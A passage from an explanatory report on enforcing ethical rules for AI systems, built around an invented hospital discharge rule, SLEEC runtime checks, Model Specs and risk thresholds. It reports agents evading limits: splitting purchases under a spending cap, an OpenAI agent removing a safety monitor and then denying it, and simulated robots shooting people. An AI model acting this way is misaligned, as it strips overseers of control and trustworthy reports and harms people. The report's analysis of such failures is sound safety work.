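Feng and colleagues tried their method on nine systems, including one that directs patients through triage in an emergency department. Small teams wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them. The rules contained 62 faults, about one for every four rules. This is good evidence that careful people overlook faults when they write rules. The trial is weaker evidence about whether hospital staff could use the method, because everyone who wrote the rules, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, also co-wrote the paper. *LEGOS-SLEEC*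 (2025) describes a newer version of the software, which explains each fault in readable language. Eight stakeholders took part in a preliminary study of it, too few to establish whether hospital staff could use it.

Conflicts can also be caught before there are many rules to search. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write human values as goals alongside the system's ordinary goals and derive SLEEC rules from them. Stakeholders can then negotiate over clashing values while the system is still being designed. The researchers demonstrate this on a network of medical body sensors.

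### A rule for the hospital

The invented hospital can follow the same steps. The principle is safety, and one stand-in for a safe discharge is that a doctor has read a heart tracing. The software can look this up in the patient's record, along with whether the nurse noted chest pain. Suppose that doctors, nurses, a patients' representative and the supplier's engineers agree on this rule, which they call H1:

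```
H1  when HomeAdviceDrafted then ShowAdvice within 1 minute
    unless (chestPain and (not tracingRead)) then HoldForTracing
```

Capitalized names are events and actions, and the others are facts the software can look up. The software drafts the advice "can go home" when its risk estimate is low enough. If the patient has chest pain and no doctor has read a tracing, the software deletes the draft and sends a nurse a request to take one. After a doctor has read the tracing, the software estimates the risk again, and H1 applies to any new draft.

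H1 has nearly the same fault as R3. A patient with severe dementia may be unable to report chest pain, so the nurse leaves the field blank. The software treats the blank as "no chest pain" and shows the advice without a tracing. The team can repair the rule by asking whether the nurse has ruled chest pain out:

```
H1′ when HomeAdviceDrafted then ShowAdvice within 1 minute
    unless ((not chestPainRuledOut) and (not tracingRead)) then HoldForTracing
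```

| Has a doctor read a tracing? | Chest pain in the record | H1 | H1′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, no or blank | Show advice | Show advice |
| No | Yes | Hold | Hold |
| No | No | Show advice | Show advice |
| No | Blank | Show advice | Hold |

A tester can create a patient record for each row and check whether the software does what the table requires. H1′ is also a required condition, since it applies no matter how low the estimated risk is.

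If nurses leave the field blank for 500 of the 10,000 patients a year, the repaired rule, H1′, could lead to as many as 500 extra tracings. The hospital might accept that, or it might train nurses to fill in the field.

Deleting the draft ties the delay to the missing fact. Copying R3 and banning the advice for a fixed time would work badly. If a doctor read the tracing after 10 minutes, a 60-minute ban, for example, would hold back the advice for another 50, and if the tracing took 90 minutes, the ban would end before anyone had read it.

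### Two other routes

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, describes a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. A project team studies where people will use the system, collects the values that matter to them using several ethical theories, and ranks those values. It then writes "ethical value requirements" and derives technical requirements from them, keeping a record that links each requirement to a value. This process is largely the same as the first two SLEEC stages, with more detail on who should do what. But the standard does not give the requirements a fixed logical form, so a program could not check them for contradictions as it can with SLEEC rules. A hospital could sensibly use IEEE 7000 to organise the discussion and SLEEC rules to write down the result.

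The AI Ethics Impact Group, a mostly German group of researchers led by the engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation, published a different scheme in 2020. It breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are facts that an assessor can check. Under transparency, for example, one criterion concerns the origin of the data. An indicator for it is whether the developers documented that origin, and the observables range from complete records to none. The results contribute to a rating from A to G, like the one on a refrigerator's energy label.

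Such a label would help the hospital compare products before buying one. But it describes the product as a whole, so software with an A for transparency could still send a patient with chest pain home without a heart tracing. Someone also has to decide how much documentation deserves an A, which is the same kind of judgement as choosing an exception to a SLEEC rule.

### Objections to the method

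Critics can object that a stand-in loses the meaning of the principle. Townsend and colleagues largely concede this. They say that rules about privacy put only certain key features of privacy into practice, and they do not claim to reduce the principle to rules. Their reply is fair as long as nobody confuses passing the test with honouring the principle, but hospitals have a strong incentive to do so. If the stand-in for human oversight is a doctor's signature, a doctor who clicks "accept" on every recommendation passes. Still, a hospital has to rely on some stand-in, and a written one is easier to criticise. A reader who thinks about an unconscious person can see what is wrong with R3, but would find it much harder to see what is wrong with a policy to "respect autonomy".

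Disagreement among stakeholders is a more serious difficulty. Some people would want the curtains closed while they were undressed, however distressed they were when they asked. In the hospital, a heart specialist may want a tracing for everyone over 40, while the nurses who would have to take the tracings may not. Townsend and colleagues don't expect discussion to resolve every conflict and warn that it may expose deeper ones. They argue that an inclusive process still gives the result legitimacy, and that people can at least agree on how to proceed when they can't resolve a conflict. That seems right, but the legitimacy depends on who takes part. In the study by Feng and colleagues, between two and five people wrote the rules for each system. A group that small can produce consistent rules but can hardly represent everyone who visits an emergency department.

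No set of rules is complete. Alan Turing made this point in 1950 about rules for human conduct. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) similarly notes that engineers find it very hard to turn what seems obviously reasonable to people into requirements for machines. Townsend and colleagues agree, and add that a principle that included every possible exception would be too long to learn or use. They suggest adding exceptions until another round no longer increases confidence in the rule. Calinescu and colleagues say that formal criteria for when to stop are still an unsolved problem.

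How much a rule's incompleteness matters depends on what the system does in cases nobody anticipated. SLEEC rules limit a system that already has a job, so it carries on with that job where no rule applies. H1 and H1′ have equally few exceptions, but when information is missing, H1 lets the advice through and H1′ holds it back. Teams cannot anticipate every case, but they can choose what the system does when the record has a gap. For the care robot, unlike the advice system, the safer choice is to act and make the call, because someone could die if it does not.

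### Preferences settled while the system runs

All the rules so far depend on people being able to settle the trade-offs before the system goes into use. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) doubt that they can in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, because preferences differ between people and change with time and place. They borrow the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics", the non-negotiable requirements of law, regulation and safety, and "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits, where several options may be defensible.

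Autili and colleagues give the example of a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but how closely the drone may fly to wildlife, or how much it may record near houses, could depend on the season and on what the neighbours think. They want the system to collect such preferences while it operates, detect conflicts and negotiate a compromise within the fixed limits. The designers would then specify how the system gathers and updates preferences, but leave many of the preferences themselves open.

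The paper is a research agenda and proposes no concrete solution. Its open questions are how to prevent manipulation, how to represent people who are affected but don't take part, and how an auditor could reconstruct why the system chose a particular compromise.

Troquard and colleagues show a much simpler version of the idea, for a queue at a public office. Ana holds number 3 and has agreed to let blind people go ahead of her. Luc holds number 5, is blind and has asked for priority. When number 3 comes up, the system calls Luc and thanks Ana. The designers fixed the rule in advance, and the users supplied the preferences that decide how it applies. This avoids negotiation but works only for preferences the designers foresaw. De Sanctis and colleagues built software that lets people add or remove the rules themselves while the robot is running.

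The hospital could let patients choose how much they want to hear about the software's role in their care, but it should not let the software negotiate over whether a patient with chest pain needs a tracing. A patient who refuses the tracing falls between these cases, because consent to a medical test is a matter of law. The hospital should probably send that case to a doctor. Somebody has to decide in advance what is negotiable, so the proposal reduces the number of trade-offs that people must settle beforehand but doesn't eliminate them.

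### Conditions that hold to a degree

Many conditions in SLEEC rules are matters of degree. A user can be more or less distressed, and someone in a shirt and socks is partly dressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents these conditions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

The user, rather than the engineers, decides what counts as being dressed by giving each kind of garment a score and setting a threshold. In one example, tops score 0.4, skirts and trousers score 0.5 each, and the threshold is 0.8. A shirt alone doesn't count as being dressed, but a shirt and trousers do, because their scores add up to 0.9.

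For distress, the system uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how well each reading fits categories such as "medium" and "high", then applies rules that link combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress. These three levels count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (sum of level × weight) ÷ (sum of weights)

Each rule's weight is the degree to which its least-satisfied condition holds. If one rule indicated medium distress (0.5) with a weight of 0.55 and another indicated high distress (0.8) with a weight of 0.45, the score would be 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi report this score for their worked case but don't give the weights. They set the threshold for "highly distressed" at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

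The method handles borderline cases better than a single yes-or-no test of heart rate would, because several weak signs can add up. Engineers can also see exactly which numbers they have to defend. But the robot must still either open the curtains or keep them closed, so a tiny change in a reading can change the decision. The threshold of 0.6 comes from the shape of the curves the researchers chose, and they have not tested it on distressed people. Some of the categories also look doubtful. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 90 to 153 beats per minute counts as "medium", but that range fits exercise better than getting dressed.

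## Choosing where each rule is enforced

Under H1′, the software holds back the advice "can go home" until a nurse has ruled out chest pain or a doctor has read a heart tracing. Somebody still has to decide which part of the hospital's system makes this happen. There are at least five places for such a rule:

- **Design and permissions.** Engineers limit what the system is able to do. For example, they give the discharge software no permission to change the patient's record, so it cannot mark a tracing as read.
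- **Training.** The supplier trains the AI model on examples in which it asks for a tracing instead of advising discharge.
- **A runtime check.** A separate program looks at the record after the software has drafted its advice and before the doctor sees it.
- **A person.** The doctor looks for the tracing before signing.
- **A later audit.** Once a month, someone searches for patients who went home without a tracing. This is too late for those patients, but it can reveal that a check is broken.

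### A method for placing rules

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to choose between these places for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email or a payment system. The method rewrites an aim from a standard or a company policy as a control with seven parts. One example is that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders. The table applies the seven parts to H1′.

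| Part | Koch's purchasing rule | H1′ |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Purchasing agent | Discharge software |
| Type of action | Create a purchase order | Show the advice "can go home" |
| What the action affects | A vendor's record | The doctor's decision about a patient |
| Condition | The vendor is on the approved list | A nurse has ruled out chest pain, or a doctor has read a tracing |
| Decision | Allow or deny | Show the advice, or hold it and request a tracing |
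| Evidence | Signed record of the decision | Log of the time and of the facts the check used |
| Owner | Procurement department | Head of the emergency department |

SLEEC rules have no place for the last two parts. The owner matters because rules need maintenance. If H1′ delays patients every night because the tracing machine is on another floor, the owner should deal with that.

Koch then uses six criteria to judge whether a control suits a runtime check:

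- The harm has to be prevented before the action, because a later review would come too late.
- A machine can observe the relevant facts in advance.
- The rule is crisp enough to write down as an instruction.
- Applying it takes little social or ethical judgement.
- Mistakes are hard to undo.
- A log can show clearly what the check did.

He adds that people must be able to tolerate the interruption. H1′ does well on all of these, provided the tracings don't take too long.

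Koch's main example is an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. One requirement is that a person approve any purchase above EUR 5,000. This suits a runtime check because the price is available before the agent places the order, and comparing two numbers takes no judgement. The figure is only an illustration, and Koch notes that neither ISO nor NIST implies such a threshold. Another requirement is that supplier ranking remain "fair, explainable, and contestable". Koch rates this as a poor candidate for a runtime check because no crisp test captures it. He assigns it to the design of the ranking, to periodic audits, and to people who review exceptions.

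The company could still automate part of the fairness requirement, for instance by checking that the agent scored every quote on the same published criteria. But those criteria might favour large suppliers, and the ranking would pass the check anyway. Koch warns about this when he asks whether a control has reduced a broad requirement to a misleading rule of thumb.

An agent could get around even the spending limit by splitting a purchase. If it needs goods worth EUR 9,000, it could place two orders of EUR 4,500, and a check applied to one order at a time would allow both. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of existing authorisation software, which judges each request separately. An agent might read a confidential file and later send a message outside the company, and each step could be permitted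 although the combination leaks the file. Tallam proposes a check that keeps track of what the agent has already done. For the purchasing agent, this check could add up its orders from each supplier over a month.

Koch proposes a design but did not test it in an experiment. Nobody has shown that two teams using his criteria would put the same rule in the same place, and he doesn't say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict, as they can when a rule concerns urgent, irreversible harm but also requires a lot of judgement. His default is to involve a person in ambiguous or high-impact decisions, which is sensible but takes staff time. The method is still useful as a checklist, since a team that fills in the seven parts will quickly notice if its software cannot observe the condition.

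### A runtime check in a robot

SLEEC@run.time, which De Sanctis and colleagues built for their rehabilitation robot, enforces rules at runtime. A monitor turns sensor readings into facts that the rules use. For example, a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "the room is too warm". A second component, the enforcer, applies the nine rules to these facts and works out what the robot must do. A third translates the result into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. The robot's ordinary planning software stays separate, so engineers can change the rules without rewriting that software.

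The researchers generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. A program on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, supplied the simulated conditions and recorded the returned tasks. The rules ran on a separate computer connected by WiFi. In all 750 cases the system chose the action that the rules required.

The whole process added 76.1 milliseconds on average, with a range of 63 to 104. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds, and most of the rest was spent passing data between programs. Staff at the hospital would not notice this delay, but a car at 108 km/h would travel about 2.3 metres in that time, which could matter for braking.

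De Sanctis and colleagues measured evaluation time on 110 artificial sets of rules with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each main rule and each exception as a clause. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still under 300 milliseconds at around 300 clauses. The robot's nine rules have only 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a hospital.

The perfect score shows that the software applies its rules correctly when it receives correct facts, but not that the rules are good. The order of the exceptions can make the robot answer a patient's pain with encouragement, and the test counts this as correct. The simulation also bypassed the robot's cameras and other sensors, so it did not measure how often a real robot would fail to notice that someone is in pain.

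The researchers also tried the system on ARI, a humanoid robot, but only with the rule about showing the next exercise. The robot chose the right action for the conditions it encountered. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, including the one-minute rest in that rule.

### Training a model to follow principles

A supplier whose software uses a language model can also train the model to follow the rule. The developers of the leading models already do this with long documents about how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution.

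A document can affect a model's behaviour through training only if developers turn it into training data or a way of scoring answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method from Anthropic. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and the developers use these choices to reward good answers in a second round of training.

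*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI. The researchers showed a model the relevant safety rules and had it reason about them before answering. They kept the best examples, removed the rules from the prompts, and trained the model to reason the same way without seeing them. A second model, which could see the rules, then scored new answers for further training.

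After such training, the model relies on what it has learned. The supplier's engineers can read H1′ in the code of a runtime check, but they have to test a trained model on many cases to find out whether it follows H1′.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Three parts of the new version matter most at the point of decision:

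- **Uncertainty.** Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).
- **When to ask.** The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions line by line. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes it, the model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people who might regret their request on reflection, such as someone about to send an angry email. But it should not treat its own prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.
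- **Side effects.** The model should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. OpenAI moved this principle from "root" level, where nobody can override it, to "user" level, where a user can do so explicitly. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies mostly on explained reasons and the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should not take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have forbidden or would forbid if asked. Anthropic advises particular care before destructive actions, because that is when pausing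 for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid needless waiting, such as making its choices easy to reverse.

Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown. For the hospital, both have a similar weakness, because phrases such as "as needed" and "genuinely ambiguous" leave about as much open as "appropriate to the context" does in the OECD text. A person has to decide what the OECD phrase means before anyone builds the system, whereas a trained model interprets such phrases anew in each case unless the supplier adds more precise instructions.

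### Where the documents conflict

OpenAI's five values are all reasonable, but they often conflict, as human agency and harm minimisation do when a patient insists on going home before the doctor has read the tracing. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflicted. This works for a model that might otherwise help someone build a weapon, but it would be a bad rule for the care robot that has to call for help when someone is unconscious.

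*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale search for such conflicts. The researchers generated scenarios in which a model has to choose between two legitimate values and gave them to 12 leading models from four companies. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. In the scenarios that divided the models most, frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common as elsewhere. Some of these scenarios exposed contradictions between principles, and others exposed wording that could be read in several ways. The AI models that graded the answers also disagreed about what complied, so part of the measured violation rate reflects unclear text rather than models failing to follow the spec.

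### How well models comply

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI used the same words a year earlier. In early 2025, the company began collecting difficult prompts to measure compliance, and is now testing new training methods.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. They used the developers' own models as judges, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy that company's judge. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the figure is poor evidence about current ones.

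*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested how models behave when something happens outside their task. Each model controlled a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs before carrying on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

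The better models' record is encouraging, since their only task was to deliver a package. But 30 runs can't establish that a model will never shoot. A model that shoots someone in one run out of 20, on average, has about a 21% chance of shooting no one in 30 runs. A designer could remove most of this risk by not giving a delivery robot a gun.

### Trained judgement and separate checks

A trained model can respond to situations that no written rule covers, while a separate check works the same way every time but uses only the facts it was built to read. Suppose, for illustration, that H1′ should hold back the advice for 400 of the hospital's patients each year. For another 10 patients, a nurse has ticked "chest pain ruled out", although the notes mention "a tight band around the ribs".

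A model that had learned the rule and followed it 99% of the time would let about 4 of the 400 through, while a working runtime check would let none through. But the check would let all 10 of the others through, because it reads only the tick box. A model that reads the notes might catch some of those 10, though the supplier could not promise how many.

The hospital would therefore do best to use both, and their mistakes would probably overlap only in part. This advantage shrinks if the check is a language model that judges whether an action looks safe. Koch cites a test in which leading models, without special safeguards, recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better, but such a check is not as predictable as looking up a tracing.

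For the hospital, a reasonable division might look like this:

| Rule | Main place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software may not discharge a patient itself | Design and permissions | It never needs this power |
| No advice to go home until chest pain is ruled out or a doctor has read a tracing | Runtime check | The facts are in the record and the harm may be irreversible |
| Point out anything in the notes that seems to contradict the advice | Training | Nobody can list every possible contradiction |
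| Decide what to do when a patient refuses a tracing | A person | It depends on consent and on the patient's reasons |
| Advice should be as reliable for older patients as for younger ones | Later audit | It shows up only across many patients |

Most of these rules also need support from a second place. Permissions are especially important for the runtime check, because it gives little protection if the system it monitors can switch it off. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. In the hospital, the discharge software should have no access to the program that enforces H1′. It should also be unable to edit the chest pain field, or it could satisfy the rule by filling in the answer itself.

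## Setting the threshold for acting

H1′ does not need a risk estimate, but once a patient has passed that check, the software still has to decide whether a risk of 0.7% is low enough for the advice "can go home". The hospital can work out the threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be.

### Weighing a miss against a review

Suppose the software can either advise discharge or send the case to a senior doctor for review. Discharge costs nothing if the patient is well and a great deal if the patient is seriously ill. A review always costs something, including the doctor's time, the use of a bed and a longer wait for everyone else. On average, sending a patient home is the cheaper choice if

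risk × cost of a miss < cost of a review

Dividing both sides by the cost of a miss gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 reviews. The threshold is then 1%. Sending home the patient at 0.7% has an expected harm equal to 0.7 reviews, which is less than one review, so the software advises discharge. If a miss were as bad as 1,000 reviews, the threshold would be 0.1% and the same patient would see the senior doctor.

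The table counts one review as one unit and applies the 1% threshold to the hospital's 10,000 patients, 200 of whom are seriously ill. It assumes that 7,000 patients fall below the threshold, with an average risk of 0.3%.

| Policy | Reviews | Misses | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nobody | 0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Review everybody | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Review patients at 1% or more | 3,000 | 21 | 3,000 + 2,100 = 5,100 |

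These figures hold only if the software's probabilities can be trusted and a review catches every serious illness.

The general rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), a paper on pattern recognition. A system should reject a case, or abstain, when the expected loss from its best answer is higher than the loss from rejecting. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible answers in which the loss from a rejection is a fifth of the loss from a mistake. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. The exact probability doesn't matter within each range, so 88% and 96% both lead to "yes".

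One of the hospital's two mistakes is much worse than the other, so its middle band is lopsided. If an unnecessary admission cost as much as five reviews, the software should recommend a review for everyone between 1% and 80%, and admission without a review for everyone above 80%.

Doctors have their own version of this rule, named after Pauker and Kassirer. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, present it, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

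1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. In the hospital, reviewing an ill patient avoids a loss of 100 and costs 1, so B is 99. Reviewing a healthy patient costs 1, so H is 1, and the threshold is again 1%.

The formula can also be used in reverse to find the relative harms that a threshold implies. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* notes that a threshold of 10% counts a miss as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and that a threshold of 50% counts them as equally harmful. Software that reports the more likely outcome uses a 50% threshold, so it treats a missed heart attack as no worse than an unnecessary review, which a hospital would probably not agree to if asked.

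### When nobody can name the cost

Many people will refuse to measure a death in doctors' time. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that Chow's rule is hard to apply when the losses from errors and rejections are in different units. They analyse two alternatives. An organisation can set a maximum selective risk and have the system decide as many cases as possible within it, or it can set a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the risk of each case. A hospital whose senior doctors can manage 3,000 reviews a year could start from that number and arrive at the 1% threshold without stating how much of the doctors' time it would spend to prevent a death, though the threshold would still imply an amount.

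A maximum selective risk of 1% is much looser than a threshold of 1%. Suppose another 2,000 of the hospital's patients have an average risk of 3%. If the software sent them home too, it would miss 81 of 9,000 patients, a selective risk of 0.9%. The hospital would still meet its 1% limit, because the 7,000 safest patients would bring down the average. But the yearly cost would rise from 5,100 to 9,100, nearly as much as reviewing everybody.

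### Who may set the ratio

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) had to decide what rate of missed cardiac events was acceptable for its 2018 policy on chest pain. According to ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018), most emergency physicians try to miss fewer than 1% of major cardiac events, meaning cardiac deaths, heart attacks and procedures to restore blood flow within 30 days. ACEP's committee thought 2% was more realistic because it doubted that further testing to get below that rate does more good than harm. Jerry Jones, a physician who commented on the article, replied that doctors should aim for zero and asked whether the extra testing was supposed to be worth it to patients or to insurance companies.

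Other clinicians are closer to Jones than to the committee. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, asked 126 people at an emergency medicine conference what risk they would accept when discharging a patient. Half chose 0.01% or 0.1%, and only 31% were comfortable with the official 1% to 2%. Used as thresholds, these answers imply that one miss is as bad as somewhere between 50 and 10,000 reviews. The respondents were volunteers from an event with 2,187 online attendees, and the word "missed" in the question may have suggested negligence. Still, answers from people who do the same job differed by a factor of up to 200, so a supplier that asks one friendly doctor for a number could get one from anywhere in that range.

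Samuels and colleagues suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the caution. A doctor who misses a heart attack may be sued, but one who orders an unnecessary hospital stay is less likely to be blamed if the patient catches an infection during it. The software company has similar incentives, since the hospital pays for the reviews, so neither doctors nor the company should set the ratio alone.

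*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a better arrangement. In a programme called PREDICT, developers show the clinical team how many alerts each of several thresholds would produce, what share of the alerts would be correct and what share of cases they would catch. The team then chooses a threshold, taking its own workload into account. This lets people who understand the consequences decide, but it leaves out patients. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients struggled to understand why a tool recommended a mental health referral above a 30% risk of postpartum depression. One asked, "what about those people in the middle?"

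Patients may also want a different threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number for how much the patient minds it. Someone who minds a review twice as much as the hospital assumed would have a threshold of 2%. The hospital could reasonably publish a default ratio, agreed with clinicians and patients' representatives, and let a doctor depart from it after talking to the patient.

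A published ratio would also provide a partial measure of proportionality, which UNESCO's paragraph 25 requires without saying how to measure it. With a threshold of 1%, the hospital is willing to carry out 100 reviews to prevent one miss. People can debate whether 100 is too many more easily than they can debate whether a risk is "unreasonable". Proportionality also involves things the ratio doesn't measure, such as whether a cheaper test would do the same job and whether the long waits fall mainly on older patients.

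### Irreversible harm and harmful delay

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends stating for each threshold what happens above and below it, how much of each error is acceptable and whether the action is reversible. Reversibility matters because a miss is worse when it is permanent. Suppose that half of the hospital's missed patients come back in time for treatment. If a miss that doctors can still put right is as bad as 20 reviews and a permanent one is as bad as 180, the average miss is as bad as 100 reviews.

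For patients who live alone, two hours from the nearest hospital, perhaps nine misses in ten would be permanent. The average harm from a miss rises to the equivalent of 0.9 × 180 + 0.1 × 20 = 164 reviews, and the threshold falls to about 0.6%. The patient at 0.7% should now have a review, although the estimated risk has not changed.

Delay pushes the threshold the other way. *Time to Move On* (Weinstock, Finnerty and Pallaci, 2019) stresses that a hospital stay has its own risks, and describes a basic model in which doctors keep testing until the tests are more dangerous than the suspected disease. Samuels and colleagues cite a US report that 4% of inpatients caught at least one infection in hospital. If the department is so full one night that each review does three times the usual harm to the people waiting, the hospital's threshold would be 3%. The arithmetic is correct, but an understaffed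 hospital could use it to justify almost any discharge. A sensible hospital would set an upper limit on the threshold in advance and treat reaching it often as a reason to hire doctors.

The same arithmetic works for the care robot. If failing to call for help is as bad as 200 needless calls, the robot should call whenever the chance that the person on the floor needs help is above 0.5%.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, build the cost of holding back into a formula for language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an unnecessary refusal loses C points. The model should answer when its probability of being correct is at least

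(L − C) ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 9 points and refusing loses no points, the model needs 90% confidence to answer. If an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points, the threshold drops to 70%.

All these calculations depend on what counts as a miss. Weinstock and colleagues describe a 65-year-old man with chest pain on exertion who sees his heart specialist, has a scan of his arteries the following week and then has a procedure to open them. Most doctors would call this good care. If an emergency department had sent the same man home and he had then followed the same path, researchers would have recorded a missed cardiac event. In one study cited by Samuels and colleagues, 58% of recorded events were procedures of this kind. If that share applied to a patient with a 2% risk of any event, the risk of death or a heart attack would be 0.84%. The patient would be above a 1% threshold if procedures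 counted as misses and below it if they didn't, so the hospital has to define a miss before it decides how much weight to give one.

### Telling a language model what mistakes cost

A supplier whose software uses a language model might try to put the threshold in the prompt. The prompts in some recent tests instruct the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and state that a wrong answer loses 9 points. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows that this scoring is Chow's rule on a different scale. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t), so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points.

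Models have been bad at following instructions to weigh the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, including very hard exam questions that they mostly got wrong, and explicitly telling them to use their own confidence made little difference. The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, using each model's stated confidence. On the hardest test, this improved the average score of all ten models under high penalties, though the scores stayed below zero.

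Those models date from 2025, but greater ability has not reliably fixed the problem. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the unanswerable ones, against GPT-5's 80%, and scored slightly lower overall. The ranking depends on how heavily each mistake counts, which AI judges estimated by comparing questions in groups of four. Training may help eventually, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which a model was trained with many different confidence targets and still gave false answers at much the same rate whatever the target. For now, the supplier should have the model estimate the risk and use ordinary code to compare that estimate with 1%.

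### Required conditions and scores

The threshold applies to a single number that combines all the software's information about a patient, whereas H1′ is a condition that must be met. In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) argues that every consequential AI decision needs conditions of this kind. Lavi is an independent researcher with an interest in promoting his own protocol, and the paper contains a formal argument and a hypothetical case but no experiment.

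In one example, an online platform's AI proposes to disable a user's account. Automated systems have repeatedly flagged the account, it resembles known malicious accounts, it has a history of suspicious activity, and the model is highly confident. But nobody has checked the context, such as whether someone broke into the user's device or a group coordinated false reports. A system that adds up the signals would disable the account. Under Lavi's "Right-to-Act" rule, a system may act only if every required condition holds, so with the context unchecked, it would pass the case to a person or ask for more information.

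Lavi turns this into a proof. A scoring system gives each signal a value x between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight w that is zero or more, and acts if the total reaches a threshold θ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

A scoring system is not equivalent to a list of required conditions. If any required condition fails but the other signals are strong enough to reach θ by themselves, the scoring system acts even though the list forbids it. Lavi adds that no choice of weights can fix this unless the score becomes a list of hard conditions.

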